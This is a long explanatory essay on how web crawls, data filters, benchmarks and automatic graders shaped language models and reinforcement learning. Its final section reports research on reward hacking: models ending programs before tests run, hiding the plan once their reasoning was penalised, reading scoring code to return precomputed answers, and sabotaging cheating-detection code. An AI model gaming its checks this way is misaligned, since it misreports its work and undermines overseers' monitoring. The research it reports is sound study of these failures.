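ImageNet needed 49,000 workers to label what each picture showed. Text used to train a language model needs no such labels, because the model learns by predicting the next word. From about 2018, language researchers increasingly trained their models on ordinary web pages, which exist in far greater numbers than anyone could annotate. A model's performance on a subject depended a good deal on how many pages about it a crawler had copied and how many of those the developers' filters kept.

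### From set tasks to plain text

Language researchers used to pick a task, such as translation, and collect examples with answers. In a 2009 essay, Alon Halevy, Peter Norvig and Fernando Pereira of Google argued that which tasks succeeded had depended on the supply of such examples. They thought speech recognition and translation had succeeded because people transcribe and translate every day for their own purposes. They advised colleagues to use the large datasets that already existed instead of hoping for annotated ones. Paullada and colleagues cite the essay in describing how the field came to reject skilled annotation as "slow and expensive to acquire" and turned to mass collection from the web.

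OpenAI took this advice further with GPT-2, which it trained "simply to predict the next word" in 40 gigabytes of web text, according to its *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Radford, Wu and colleagues explained in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* why that might be enough. They thought a general system might need hundreds or thousands of labelled datasets, while the two most ambitious attempts to train one system on many tasks had combined 10 and 17. But web pages already show people doing many kinds of tasks. One page in the training text quotes a man who hates the word "perfume" and finds it "somewhat better in French: 'parfum'", so a model has to translate to predict the last word.

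GPT-2 calculates the probability of a text by multiplying the probabilities of its successive words, as IBM's speech group did with word counts, but it can take into account about a thousand earlier tokens instead of two words. Training adjusts the weights to make this product larger for real text. Training on a labelled dataset has the same objective but counts only the tokens that form the answer. A model that predicted all text perfectly would therefore also give the right answers wherever text contains them. In 2019, it was an open question whether a real model would come close to perfect prediction.

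GPT-2 learned to do some tasks partly from web text, without training specifically for them. In a test of conversational questions about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, compared with 89 for people. It equalled or beat three of four earlier systems without using the test's 127,000 training questions. To get a summary, the researchers typed "TL;DR:" after a news story, because web users write this abbreviation of "too long; didn't read" before a summary. The results scored barely better than three random sentences from the story, but leaving out the cue lowered the score by 6.4 points. GPT-2 also translated a little French, although the researchers had tried to remove pages in other languages. Only about 10 megabytes of French remained, roughly 1/500 of the amount translation researchers commonly used.

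In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3, with over 100 times as many weights as GPT-2, did far better with the same approach. Researchers increasingly described a task to one general model instead of building a dataset and a system for each task. Plentiful text alone can't explain the timing of this shift, because web crawls had been free to download for years. Developers also needed the transformer, a 2017 network design that made training on so much text practical, and the computers to run it.

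### What Common Crawl copies

Most of the crawled text that developers outside the largest companies use comes from Common Crawl, a small American non-profit. Gil Elbaz founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, where he had worried that one company's data would give it a monopoly on innovation. He wanted researchers and start-ups to have a free copy of the web and wasn't thinking of language models. When GPT-3 came out, Common Crawl had one employee. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts the archive at over 300 billion pages, with 3 to 5 billion more added each month.

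Common Crawl's director and chief engineer both reject the popular description of it as a copy of the internet. In interviews for *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024), the engineer said the archive holds a very small part of the web, and the director called it an "academic sampling".

Since 2017 the crawler has chosen pages mainly by how well other sites link to theirs. Each domain gets a score called harmonic centrality:

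H(x) = sum of 1/d(y,x) over all other domains y,

where d(y,x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. Suppose 100 domains link directly to a newspaper and another 1,000 can reach it in two steps. They add 100 + 1,000/2 = 600 to its score. A village clinic with two direct links and 50 domains at two steps gets 27 from them. The crawler is more likely to visit the newspaper, and it takes more of its pages. About half the addresses it visits in a month are ones it has copied before.

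The crawler collects only some of the pages on even a large site such as Wikipedia, and it rarely stores PDFs or pictures. It skips sites that forbid it, which have long included Facebook and now include *The New York Times*. Because it runs from the United States, sites available in several languages tend to send it the English version.

Common Crawl's popularity also reinforced itself. BigScience, an international project of 2021–22, set out to build a more open and multilingual model from carefully chosen sources. It included Common Crawl text anyway, because leaving it out might have invalidated comparisons with earlier models.

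### From a crawl to training text

A raw crawl contains web code, menus, adverts and repeated pages as well as prose. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) documents every step of turning 96 Common Crawl snapshots into English training text. The researchers first extracted the main text of each page. They then removed pages whose addresses were on a list of adult sites, and kept a page only if a language detector gave it at least a 65% probability of being English.

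| After this step | Trillions of tokens left |
|---|---|
| Extraction, English detection and basic rules | 36 |
| Removing near-duplicates within each snapshot | 20 |
| Further rules on punctuation, repeated text and short lines | 15 |
| Keeping only pages rated educational (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 |

Removing duplicates from a web crawl can unexpectedly discard the better text. The researchers first compared all the snapshots, from newest to oldest, and deleted anything in an older snapshot that a newer one already contained. This left about a tenth of the text in a 2013 snapshot, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on the deleted nine tenths. Good pages tend to stay online, so later snapshots held copies of them, and the text found only in 2013 included more adverts and lists of keywords. The researchers then switched to removing duplicates only within each snapshot.

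Penedo and colleagues made such choices by training small models on different versions of the data and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks. In effect, they defined the quality of the data by those scores. C4, an earlier dataset that Google built from one snapshot, keeps only lines that end in a punctuation mark. This rule raised scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, but it removed about 30% of the text. Penedo and colleagues replaced it with milder rules. One of these, according to *GneissWeb* (2025), drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. This removes menus, and presumably many poems and shopping lists.

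### Stand-ins for good writing

Nobody can read billions of pages, so developers looked for judgements that people had already made. For GPT-2, OpenAI used votes on the discussion site Reddit. It collected pages linked in posts with a score of at least three, reasoning that other users had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". The resulting dataset, WebText, had just over 8 million documents. OpenWebText2 is a public imitation of WebText. Its *WebText Background* calls Reddit's votes "decentralized curation by design" and says that checking Common Crawl by hand is expensive.

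In 2016, 71% of Reddit's users were male and 59% were between 18 and 29, so they were not representative of the general population. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) reports that in another public copy of WebText, 1% of the sites supplied 75% of the documents, and the BBC and *The Guardian* supplied the most.

For GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish its chosen sources (Wikipedia, books and Reddit-linked pages) from random crawled pages, and favored crawled pages that resembled the chosen ones. It also sampled the chosen sources more often during training, which is why descriptions of the training data disagree. Baack says Common Crawl supplied over 80% of GPT-3's tokens, while *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) gives 60%. Common Crawl made up 410 of the 499 billion tokens OpenAI collected, or 82%,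 but only 60% of the tokens used in training. Reddit-linked pages made up under 4% of the tokens collected and 22% of those used in training.

Newer filters are based on a language model's ratings of web pages. To make FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3, a model from Meta, rate a sample of pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. They then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings and kept pages that scored 3 or more. Filtering raised a small model's score on MMLU, a test of school and university subjects, from 33% to 37%, and its score on the science questions of ARC from 46% to 57%. Developers have since used similar filters for languages other than English. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that a filter trained only on English ratings also improved models trained on 20 other languages.

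The scores depend on style as well as content. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model rewrite 100,000 web pages in Wikipedia's style without changing the information. Average scores rose under all three filters they tried, and 5% to 7% of the pages went from rejected to accepted. Three people then rated 100 of the pages whose scores had changed greatly, and their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than the language model's, though a clearer page may deserve a slightly higher score for education.

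### Whose writing the filters removed

C4's makers also dropped every page that contained a word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words". The list was another convenience, originally written to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without the list and found that it had removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, probably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. When they sorted a sample of the removed pages by topic, only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, law or politics.

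A program trained on tweets assigned each page to the kind of English it most resembled. C4's blocklist had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in White-aligned English. But the blocklist was not the main reason why African American English made up only 0.07% of the pages in C4, because by the same figures the share would have been only about 0.11% without it. Either few such pages had reached the crawl, or the program failed to recognise the dialect in text longer than a tweet.

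Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality classifier and applied it to 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles from larger schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored higher, but each effect was modest. Doubling local house prices was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in the predicted chance that an article was high-quality, and all the measured differences between schools together explained only 14% of the variation in their average scores. An article's subject mattered much more. Among opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those that used "I" or "you" scored five points lower than those that didn't.

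The classifier was also poor at judging what most people would call quality. It scored articles from unreliable news outlets much the same as articles from reliable ones, and it rated Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and drama below amateur fan fiction. Among essays from an English exam, the question a candidate answered predicted the classifier's score far better than the examiner's mark did. These results show that the classifier had learned to recognise news and encyclopaedia prose, but they don't measure the effect on GPT-3 itself, and OpenAI kept some low-scoring pages on purpose.

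Other filters also removed some kinds of pages more than others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used the "about" pages of 10.3 million websites to identify who made them, and ran ten common filters on the sites. One set of rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 47% of the pages from sites about women's fashion and 19% of those from legal sites. Fashion sites often consist of pictures and product names, so the rules removed little prose from them. The same rules affected regions more evenly, removing 26% of pages from northern Europe and 31% from East Asia. Language detectors did more harm outside English-speaking countries, because they label each page with a single language and can discard English text on pages that also contain another language.

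### Ability and frequency

The choice of training text directly affects what a model can do. *SmolLM2* (2025) compares a model trained on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu with one trained on the same amount of DCLM. Both datasets come from the same web crawl, but DCLM's filter selects pages that resemble instruction-and-answer examples and popular answers from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on school subjects, and the DCLM model did better on common-sense questions. The project settled on a mixture of 60% FineWeb-Edu and 40% DCLM.

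In 2023, Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues also traced individual facts, counting how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, BigScience's 176-billion-weight model, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000. To test whether well-known facts were simply easier, the researchers retrained a smaller model without the documents relevant to some of the questions. Its accuracy on those questions fell, which is good evidence that the documents themselves had made the difference. They estimated that models would have to become many orders of magnitude larger to learn rare facts well from the text alone.

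Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found a similar pattern in arithmetic in 2022. How often a number appears in the training text shouldn't matter there, because the rule for multiplying is the same for every number. They tested GPT-J, an open model whose training text they could search. It was over 20 percentage points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23, and 24 appears more often in that text. 24 may also be easier to multiply by, which could explain part of the gap. But across several tasks the model was often far more accurate with common numbers than with rare ones, so it had apparently learned many products separately instead of learning how to multiply.

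Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues put a rate on this for pictures in 2024. They counted how often 4,029 concepts appeared in five collections of captioned images and tested 34 models on them. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the count:

accuracy ≈ a + b × log₁₀(number of examples).

Suppose that accuracy in recognizing a kind of bird rises ten points each time the number of pictures grows tenfold. If 10,000 pictures give 40% accuracy, then 100,000 give 50%, a million give 60%, and ten million give 70%. A crawl can supply ten million pictures of dogs, but perhaps not of a rare beetle.

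These relationships describe what models of a given size learn from pretraining, and they are not fixed limits. Current models multiply two-digit numbers reliably, and a model that can search the web can look up a rare fact it never learned. Models easily learn what a crawl repeats thousands of times, but developers have to supply the rest some other way.

### Programs that come with explanations

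Programmers have put a great deal of their work on the web, mostly on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They also explain their code so that other programmers can use it. A comment such as "return the largest number in the list" often appears directly above the code that does so, and a model that learns to predict the code from the comment is learning to program from a description. Projects also include tests, bug reports and fixes. On Stack Overflow, people post questions about code and vote on the answers. Few other professions leave such a detailed public record. A doctor's reasoning about a patient, for example, usually stays in confidential notes.

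In 2021 Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI collected Python files from 54 million public GitHub projects, filtered them down to 159 gigabytes, and trained a GPT model further on them. They tested the result, Codex, on 164 new programming problems they wrote themselves, because solutions to existing problems were already on GitHub. Codex solved 28.8% of them on the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none. GPT-J solved 11.4% with about a thirtieth as many weights as GPT-3. It was trained on The Pile, a collection of 22 sources from the volunteer group EleutherAI, and almost certainly did better than GPT-3 because those sources included GitHub and Stack Overflow.

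The C4 web dataset excluded any page with a curly bracket, because the symbol is common in code and rare in prose. This was a sensible way to clean up web pages for a model meant to read and write English, but it also removed most of the example programs.

Like other text on the web, code is spread unevenly across languages. In 2022, Federico Cassano and colleagues translated Chen's Python problems into 18 other programming languages. Codex did about as well in JavaScript as in Python but much worse in little-used languages such as Racket.

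### Pictures with captions

Crawled pages also supplied labels for pictures. Many sites attach a short description to a picture for people who can't see it and for search engines. LAION, a German non-profit, searched Common Crawl for pictures with such descriptions and used OpenAI's CLIP model to keep the pairs in which the words seemed to fit the picture. This step removed about 90% of more than 50 billion pairs. The resulting dataset, LAION-5B (2022), lists 5.85 billion pictures, about 400 times as many as ImageNet, and nobody was paid to label them. The image generator Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of it.

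LAION-5B was so large that nobody had looked at most of its pictures. In 2021 Abeba Birhane, Vinay Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined an earlier version with 400 million image-text pairs and found that harmless search terms such as "Latina" returned pornography. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 entries in LAION-5B that he suspected linked to images of child sexual abuse, and outside organisations confirmed more than 1,000 of them. LAION withdrew the dataset, removed 2,236 links and published a new version in August 2024.

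Common Crawl deliberately leaves such checks to others. Its director told Baack that researchers who want to measure hate speech need data that contains it. LAION then relied on automatic filters, which missed some illegal material and removed harmless pictures unevenly. Rachel Hong and colleagues found in 2024 that a CLIP filter of this kind was more likely to discard pictures and captions related to LGBTQ people and older women.

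### A web that is closing and filling up

Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to ask particular crawlers to stay out, though compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis* (2024) found that over about a year, these files came to bar AI crawlers from at least 5% of the text in C4, and from 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for a large share of websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers. *Consent in Crisis* also found that web text is a poor match for what people ask chatbots to do.

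Opt-outs from web crawling seem so far to have had little effect on models' general knowledge. Dongyang Fan and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without the sites that had opted out, and general knowledge hardly changed, probably because many pages repeat the same facts. But the models did worse in specialised areas such as biomedical research when major publishers were missing from the training data.

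Some website owners now sell text that crawlers used to collect for free. Reddit, whose users' votes were used to select GPT-2's training text, agreed in 2024 to license its posts to Google for a reported $60 million a year. *The New York Times* is suing OpenAI but licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. In January 2026 the foundation behind Wikipedia named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that pay for faster, more convenient access to its articles, which remain free to copy. Large companies can afford such contracts more easily than universities can, a divide that Common Crawl's founder had hoped to prevent.

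Courts have disagreed on whether training without permission is legal. In June 2025 a federal judge in San Francisco ruled that Anthropic could train on books it had bought but could not keep a library of pirated ones. The company later agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Two days after the June ruling, another judge in the same court decided for Meta, but only because the authors had shown no evidence of damage to their sales. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its models had memorised song lyrics.

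EleutherAI's Pile included a large set of pirated books and is no longer online. Its successor, the Common Pile, contains 8 terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed. Models trained on it did about as well as Meta's first Llama models of similar size, so developers could have built a capable model without most of the crawl. But the Llama models were already two years old, and gathering openly licensed text took far more care than downloading whatever was online.

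The stock of text is also finite. In 2022 Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, warned that developers might use up the best public text by 2026. Two years later they raised their estimate of the usable stock to about 300 trillion tokens and moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because well-filtered web pages had proved better than expected. The Chinese company Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 2025, so a training set about eight times larger would reach the estimated limit. Developers have turned to synthetic data partly for this reason.

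New pages are less likely than before to be written by people alone. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl and corrected for the errors of AI detectors. They estimate that in August 2026, 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022, and that the share has lately grown by 8.1 percentage points a year. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites and 27.5% on the least central, such as those of small businesses and local clubs. Developers who want human writing could therefore favour well-linked sites, but they would lose still more of the small ones.

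Quality filters may not keep out machine-edited pages. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz raised a page's educational score by having a language model rewrite it, and website owners now do much the same when they ask a chatbot to polish their text. A filter trained on a language model's ratings would therefore probably admit a higher share of machine-edited pages than random sampling from the crawl would.

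## What happens when researchers favour tasks a computer can score?

Penedo and colleagues chose their web filters by training small models and comparing their scores on eight benchmarks. They could do this because each benchmark came with answers that a program could use to score a model. Many kinds of work have no such answers, and researchers who have a choice tend to pick problems that a program can score. A ready-made score can therefore steer a field much as a ready-made dataset does, even when data is unlimited.

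### Netflix's ten per cent

Netflix wanted to recommend films that its subscribers would enjoy, which is hard to measure. For the Netflix Prize of 2006 it asked contestants to predict how many stars a subscriber would give a film, which is easy to measure. It scored them on ratings it had held back, using the root mean squared error:

RMSE = √(average of (predicted stars − actual stars)²)

Netflix's own program, Cinematch, scored 0.9525. The million dollars would go to a team that lowered this by 10%, to 0.8572.

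More than 40,000 teams competed for the Netflix Prize, and it took them almost three years to reduce the error in predicted film ratings by less than a tenth of a star. Teams found that blending many different predictors worked better than refining one, so they merged. The winner, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, combined three earlier teams and reached an error of 0.8567 in July 2009. A rival alliance got the same score but submitted 20 minutes later.

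Netflix never put the full winning system into service. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, who worked on its recommendations, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. The company had already adopted two of the 107 methods the leading team had blended in the first year, and had reworked them to handle 5 billion ratings instead of 100 million. Subscribers were also increasingly streaming films, so Netflix could see what they started, finished and abandoned, and it depended less on star ratings.

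In 2010 Yehuda Koren, a member of the winning team, worked with Paolo Cremonesi and Roberto Turrin to test whether a low error meant good recommendations. They took films that a person had given five stars, mixed each with 1,000 films the person had not rated, and checked whether a method ranked it near the top. Methods with a lower RMSE often did no better at this, and listing the most popular films beat some common methods. RMSE counts a mistake about a film nobody would recommend as heavily as a mistake about the top suggestion.

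Researchers had been predicting ratings since the early 1990s, but the Netflix contest drew far more people to the problem. It also popularised matrix factorisation, which proved useful well beyond films. The method describes each person and each film by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by multiplying the two lists together.

### Points from old video games

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error from rewards. Researchers long tested such programs on small problems they had set up themselves, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart, and these could easily end up suiting their methods. In 2013 Marc Bellemare and colleagues released the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets a program play more than 50 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. The program receives the picture on the screen and chooses among 18 joystick actions. The reward is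 the change in the game's score, so researchers did not have to design one.

DeepMind, then a small London company, showed within months what a neural network could do with these games. Its network took in the last four frames and estimated, for every action, how many points would follow. After each move it shifted its estimate towards

points just won + γ × (best estimate for the next screen),

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes distant points count for less. By 2015 the network had practised 49 games for the equivalent of 38 days each, and on 29 of them it reached at least 75% of a professional tester's score. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it scored nothing. A player there has to climb down ladders and jump over a skull before the first points appear, so a beginner pressing buttons at random gets no reward to learn from.

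The Atari games became the standard test for reinforcement learning, and their quirks affected the methods researchers developed. The console has no source of randomness, so a program could do well by memorising a sequence of moves and ignoring the screen. Marlos Machado and colleagues addressed this in 2018 by making the emulator sometimes repeat the previous action. The usual score also took little account of how much practice a program needed. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual set, but it needed billions of frames to do so on some of them. That much practice is easy to get from an emulator but not from a robot or a hospital. Łukasz Kaiser and colleagues had proposed a stricter test in 2019, which allowed about two hours of play per game.

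### Training on verifiable rewards

Language models can learn by trial and error too, if a program can mark their answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe. The developer starts with a problem whose answer is known, and the model writes 16 attempts at it, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A checker gives each attempt a reward r of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The developer then compares each reward with the rest of the group:

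advantage = (r − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose four of the 16 attempts pass. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training makes every token in the successful attempts more likely and every token in the failed ones less likely, including the reasoning that led to the answer. The model then repeats this process on other problems. DeepSeek trained its first version this way, without any example solutions, and the model's accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71.0%.

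If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The method therefore depends on abilities the model already gained in pretraining, for example from public code. In 2025, Rulin Shao and colleagues trained a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Its score on a standard test rose by 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers and by 21.4 points when they gave rewards at random. Models from other families gained little from random rewards. Much of Qwen's improvement apparently came from habits it already had, so a rise in scores after this training does not show how much the model learned from the checker.

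Mathematics and programming tasks are easy to score because people have already made ways to check them for other purposes. Contests publish their answers, proof assistants such as Lean verify each step of a formal proof, and programmers write tests to catch faults in their own software. In 2023 Carlos Jimenez and colleagues used such tests to build SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real repairs to 12 Python projects. Each repair came with tests that failed before it and passed afterwards, so a program could check whether a model had fixed the fault.

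A computer has no similar way to score advice. To train a model on whether someone should move an elderly parent into a care home, a developer would need 16 different answers and some knowledge of how each would turn out. But the family can follow only one course, the result may take years to appear, and relatives may disagree about whether it was good. The developer can quickly find out whether the person liked the answer, but people can like bad advice. Choosing a research direction and caring for someone present the same difficulty, and care also depends heavily on what happened in earlier conversations. Verifiable rewards therefore seldom train a model's values directly, and in one open model, training with these rewards changed its values only slightly.

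### A market for tasks with graders

Developers have started to buy training environments for work that has no built-in way to be scored automatically. Each environment combines a simulated workplace, a task and a grader. For example, one might contain a copy of an online shop and an instruction to return a pair of shoes. A program then checks the shop's database to see whether the refund went through.

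In September 2025, The Information reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Companies that had sold labelled data, such as Surge AI and Mercor, moved into the business, and TechCrunch reported that the start-up Mechanize was offering engineers $500,000 a year to build environments. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the field for a guide it published in January 2026, and they described prices mostly between $200 and $2,000 a task. At $1,000 a task, $1 billion would buy a million tasks.

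Makers of purpose-built training environments still save effort where they can. Mechanize proposed having a model recreate an existing program from a description, because the original's output can serve as the answer key. Office tasks that leave a record in a database are also comparatively easy to grade. Training has probably spread first to work that resembles programming.

### Is progress lopsided?

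If developers train models mainly on tasks a computer can mark, models should improve fastest at those tasks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* provides some support. It found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. A program can score those too, but Epoch AI suggests that companies had not focused their training on that format. Progress therefore seems to depend on what companies train models to do, which is only partly determined by what a computer can check. The test also had only about a year of earlier data, so it might have missed a modest acceleration.

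METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person, and it originally fitted this curve to each model's results:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. If β is 1, a model with a horizon of 27 hours succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take a person just under seven hours.

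The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

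In METR's tests, models were weaker on tasks that need judgement, but they were improving. METR staff asked models to design new tests of AI systems and found none of the designs good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newest models' test designs "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. METR had only a few such tasks, as Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, so it is not yet clear whether progress is slower than in programming or only started later.

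The Remote Labor Index covers work that no program can mark. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, in fields such as architecture, animation and game design. People compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The best agent then produced acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. This baseline can't show whether models have since improved more slowly at such work than at programming.

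Training on code could also help with tasks that have no automatic checker, such as making an animation or a floor plan, because a model often does these by writing code.

Figures from inside OpenAI are also mixed. In October 2026, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. If success depended only on how easily work can be checked, the agents should have done better at writing this code, because engineers can time it and compare its output with the old version's. Monitoring a training run depends more on noticing that something looks wrong.

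Real work seems to be harder for agents than benchmarks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the lengths of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Faisal gives Naam's figures as about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and nine at Google, while estimates based on METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher, or roughly nine and six hours. Some of this gap may come from the lack of a clear way to check the work. But employees also give agents vague instructions and leave out background that a colleague would know, which could lower success on checkable tasks too. The cause is also uncertain in a METR comparison quoted in *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*. METR thought models did unusually well on one set of programming tasks because the tasks had precise specifications, because companies already trained on similar ones, or both.

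### Judging research proposals

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people at the company still judge which ideas and results to pursue. That could reflect company policy as much as the limits of its models. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this kind of judgement directly. The team had a Claude model write proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a confident researcher's scores differed by at least two points. The team estimated that other researchers would agree with 77% of these preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with 60%, and almost all the models' results were hard to distinguish from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although they were among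 the best models on general tests of agents.

This is the clearest evidence of a weakness in judgement, but the sample is small, and each model's score could be off by about ten points. Fable 5 scored 69% on a set of pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found signs that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how well each proposal fitted that question. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong also objected to *TASTE* on the grounds that the researchers seemed to have had about ten minutes per proposal, and that Fable 5 did little reasoning and could not search the web.

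Disagreement among researchers helps explain why research judgement is hard to train. In the human results, estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before discussion. It was 68% for their confident judgements after discussion, and reached 77% only after the team dropped the close calls. A developer who used such judgements as rewards would often be rewarding one expert's opinion over another's.

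Even tests of research judgement tend to rely on numbers that someone recorded for another reason. *TastyBench* asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the paper suggests that citations may be a poor measure of research taste. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, where reviewers had already scored each paper's soundness.

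Models clearly improved first at tasks a computer can score. They have also improved on METR's judgement tasks, which is evidence against the stronger claim that they stay poor at everything else.

### Rubrics and learned graders

When no program can mark an answer, a developer can have a language model mark it using a rubric, a list of specific criteria. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, 262 doctors helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations about health. Each criterion adds or subtracts up to ten points, and a grading model decides which ones a reply meets. Suppose a model responding to a question about a feverish child could earn 7 points for asking the child's age and 5 for listing danger signs, but would lose 8 for recommending aspirin, which can seriously harm children. If the model only asks the child's age, it scores 7 out of a possible 12, or 58%.

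Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI used rubrics as rewards in 2025. Their model did better on HealthBench than one trained on a single overall mark from a grading model. Rubrics make some advice partly checkable, which may be one reason progress has spread beyond mathematics and code. But it is easier to write a criterion for asking a child's age than for noticing that a parent is too frightened to take in the answer. If the rubric leaves out the parent's fear, training doesn't reward the model for responding to it.

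A learned grader can also give high marks to bad answers, and training finds such answers. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this at OpenAI in 2022. They let one large grader stand in for human opinion, trained smaller graders to imitate it, and then trained models to please the smaller ones. The small graders' scores kept rising, while the large grader's score followed a curve:

true score = d × (α − β log d)

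Here d measures how far training has moved the model from where it started, and α and β depend on the grader. With α = 3 and β = 1, the true score peaks at d ≈ 7.4 and falls back to zero at d ≈ 20. Larger graders trained on more data delayed the decline. DeepSeek feared this effect, so it avoided learned graders when it trained its first reasoning model.

### Passing without doing the work

Fixed scores also have loopholes. In 2018 Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter trained a program on the Atari game *Q\*bert*, and it found a bug that nobody seems to have known about. After the program finished the first level, its character hopped around in a way that kept the game from advancing and earned close to a million points. This is harmless in a game, but the same kind of learning now produces software that people use.

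Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI described a more serious case in March 2025. While they were training a model to write code, it learned to make the program quit before all the tests had run, which the checker counted as a pass. The model's reasoning often included this plan, so a second model could detect the cheating by reading it. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model learned to leave the plan out but continued to cheat.

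Models cheat more when they can see how their work is scored. METR reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 runs (30%) on one set of research tasks, where it could read the scoring code. On a broader set, where it usually could not, it had cheated in 8 of 1,087 runs (0.7%). When asked to make a program faster, o3 found the correct answer that the scorer had already computed and returned it.

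Learning to cheat on one task can also affect how a model behaves elsewhere. In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming environments where those tricks worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also behaved worse in other situations. For example, when asked to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with an instruction that cheating was acceptable in these exercises. The model still cheated, but most of the bad behaviour elsewhere disappeared. The checker rewarded the same tricks both times, so the difference must have come from the instruction.

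## Did the available data cause these turns, or only accompany them?

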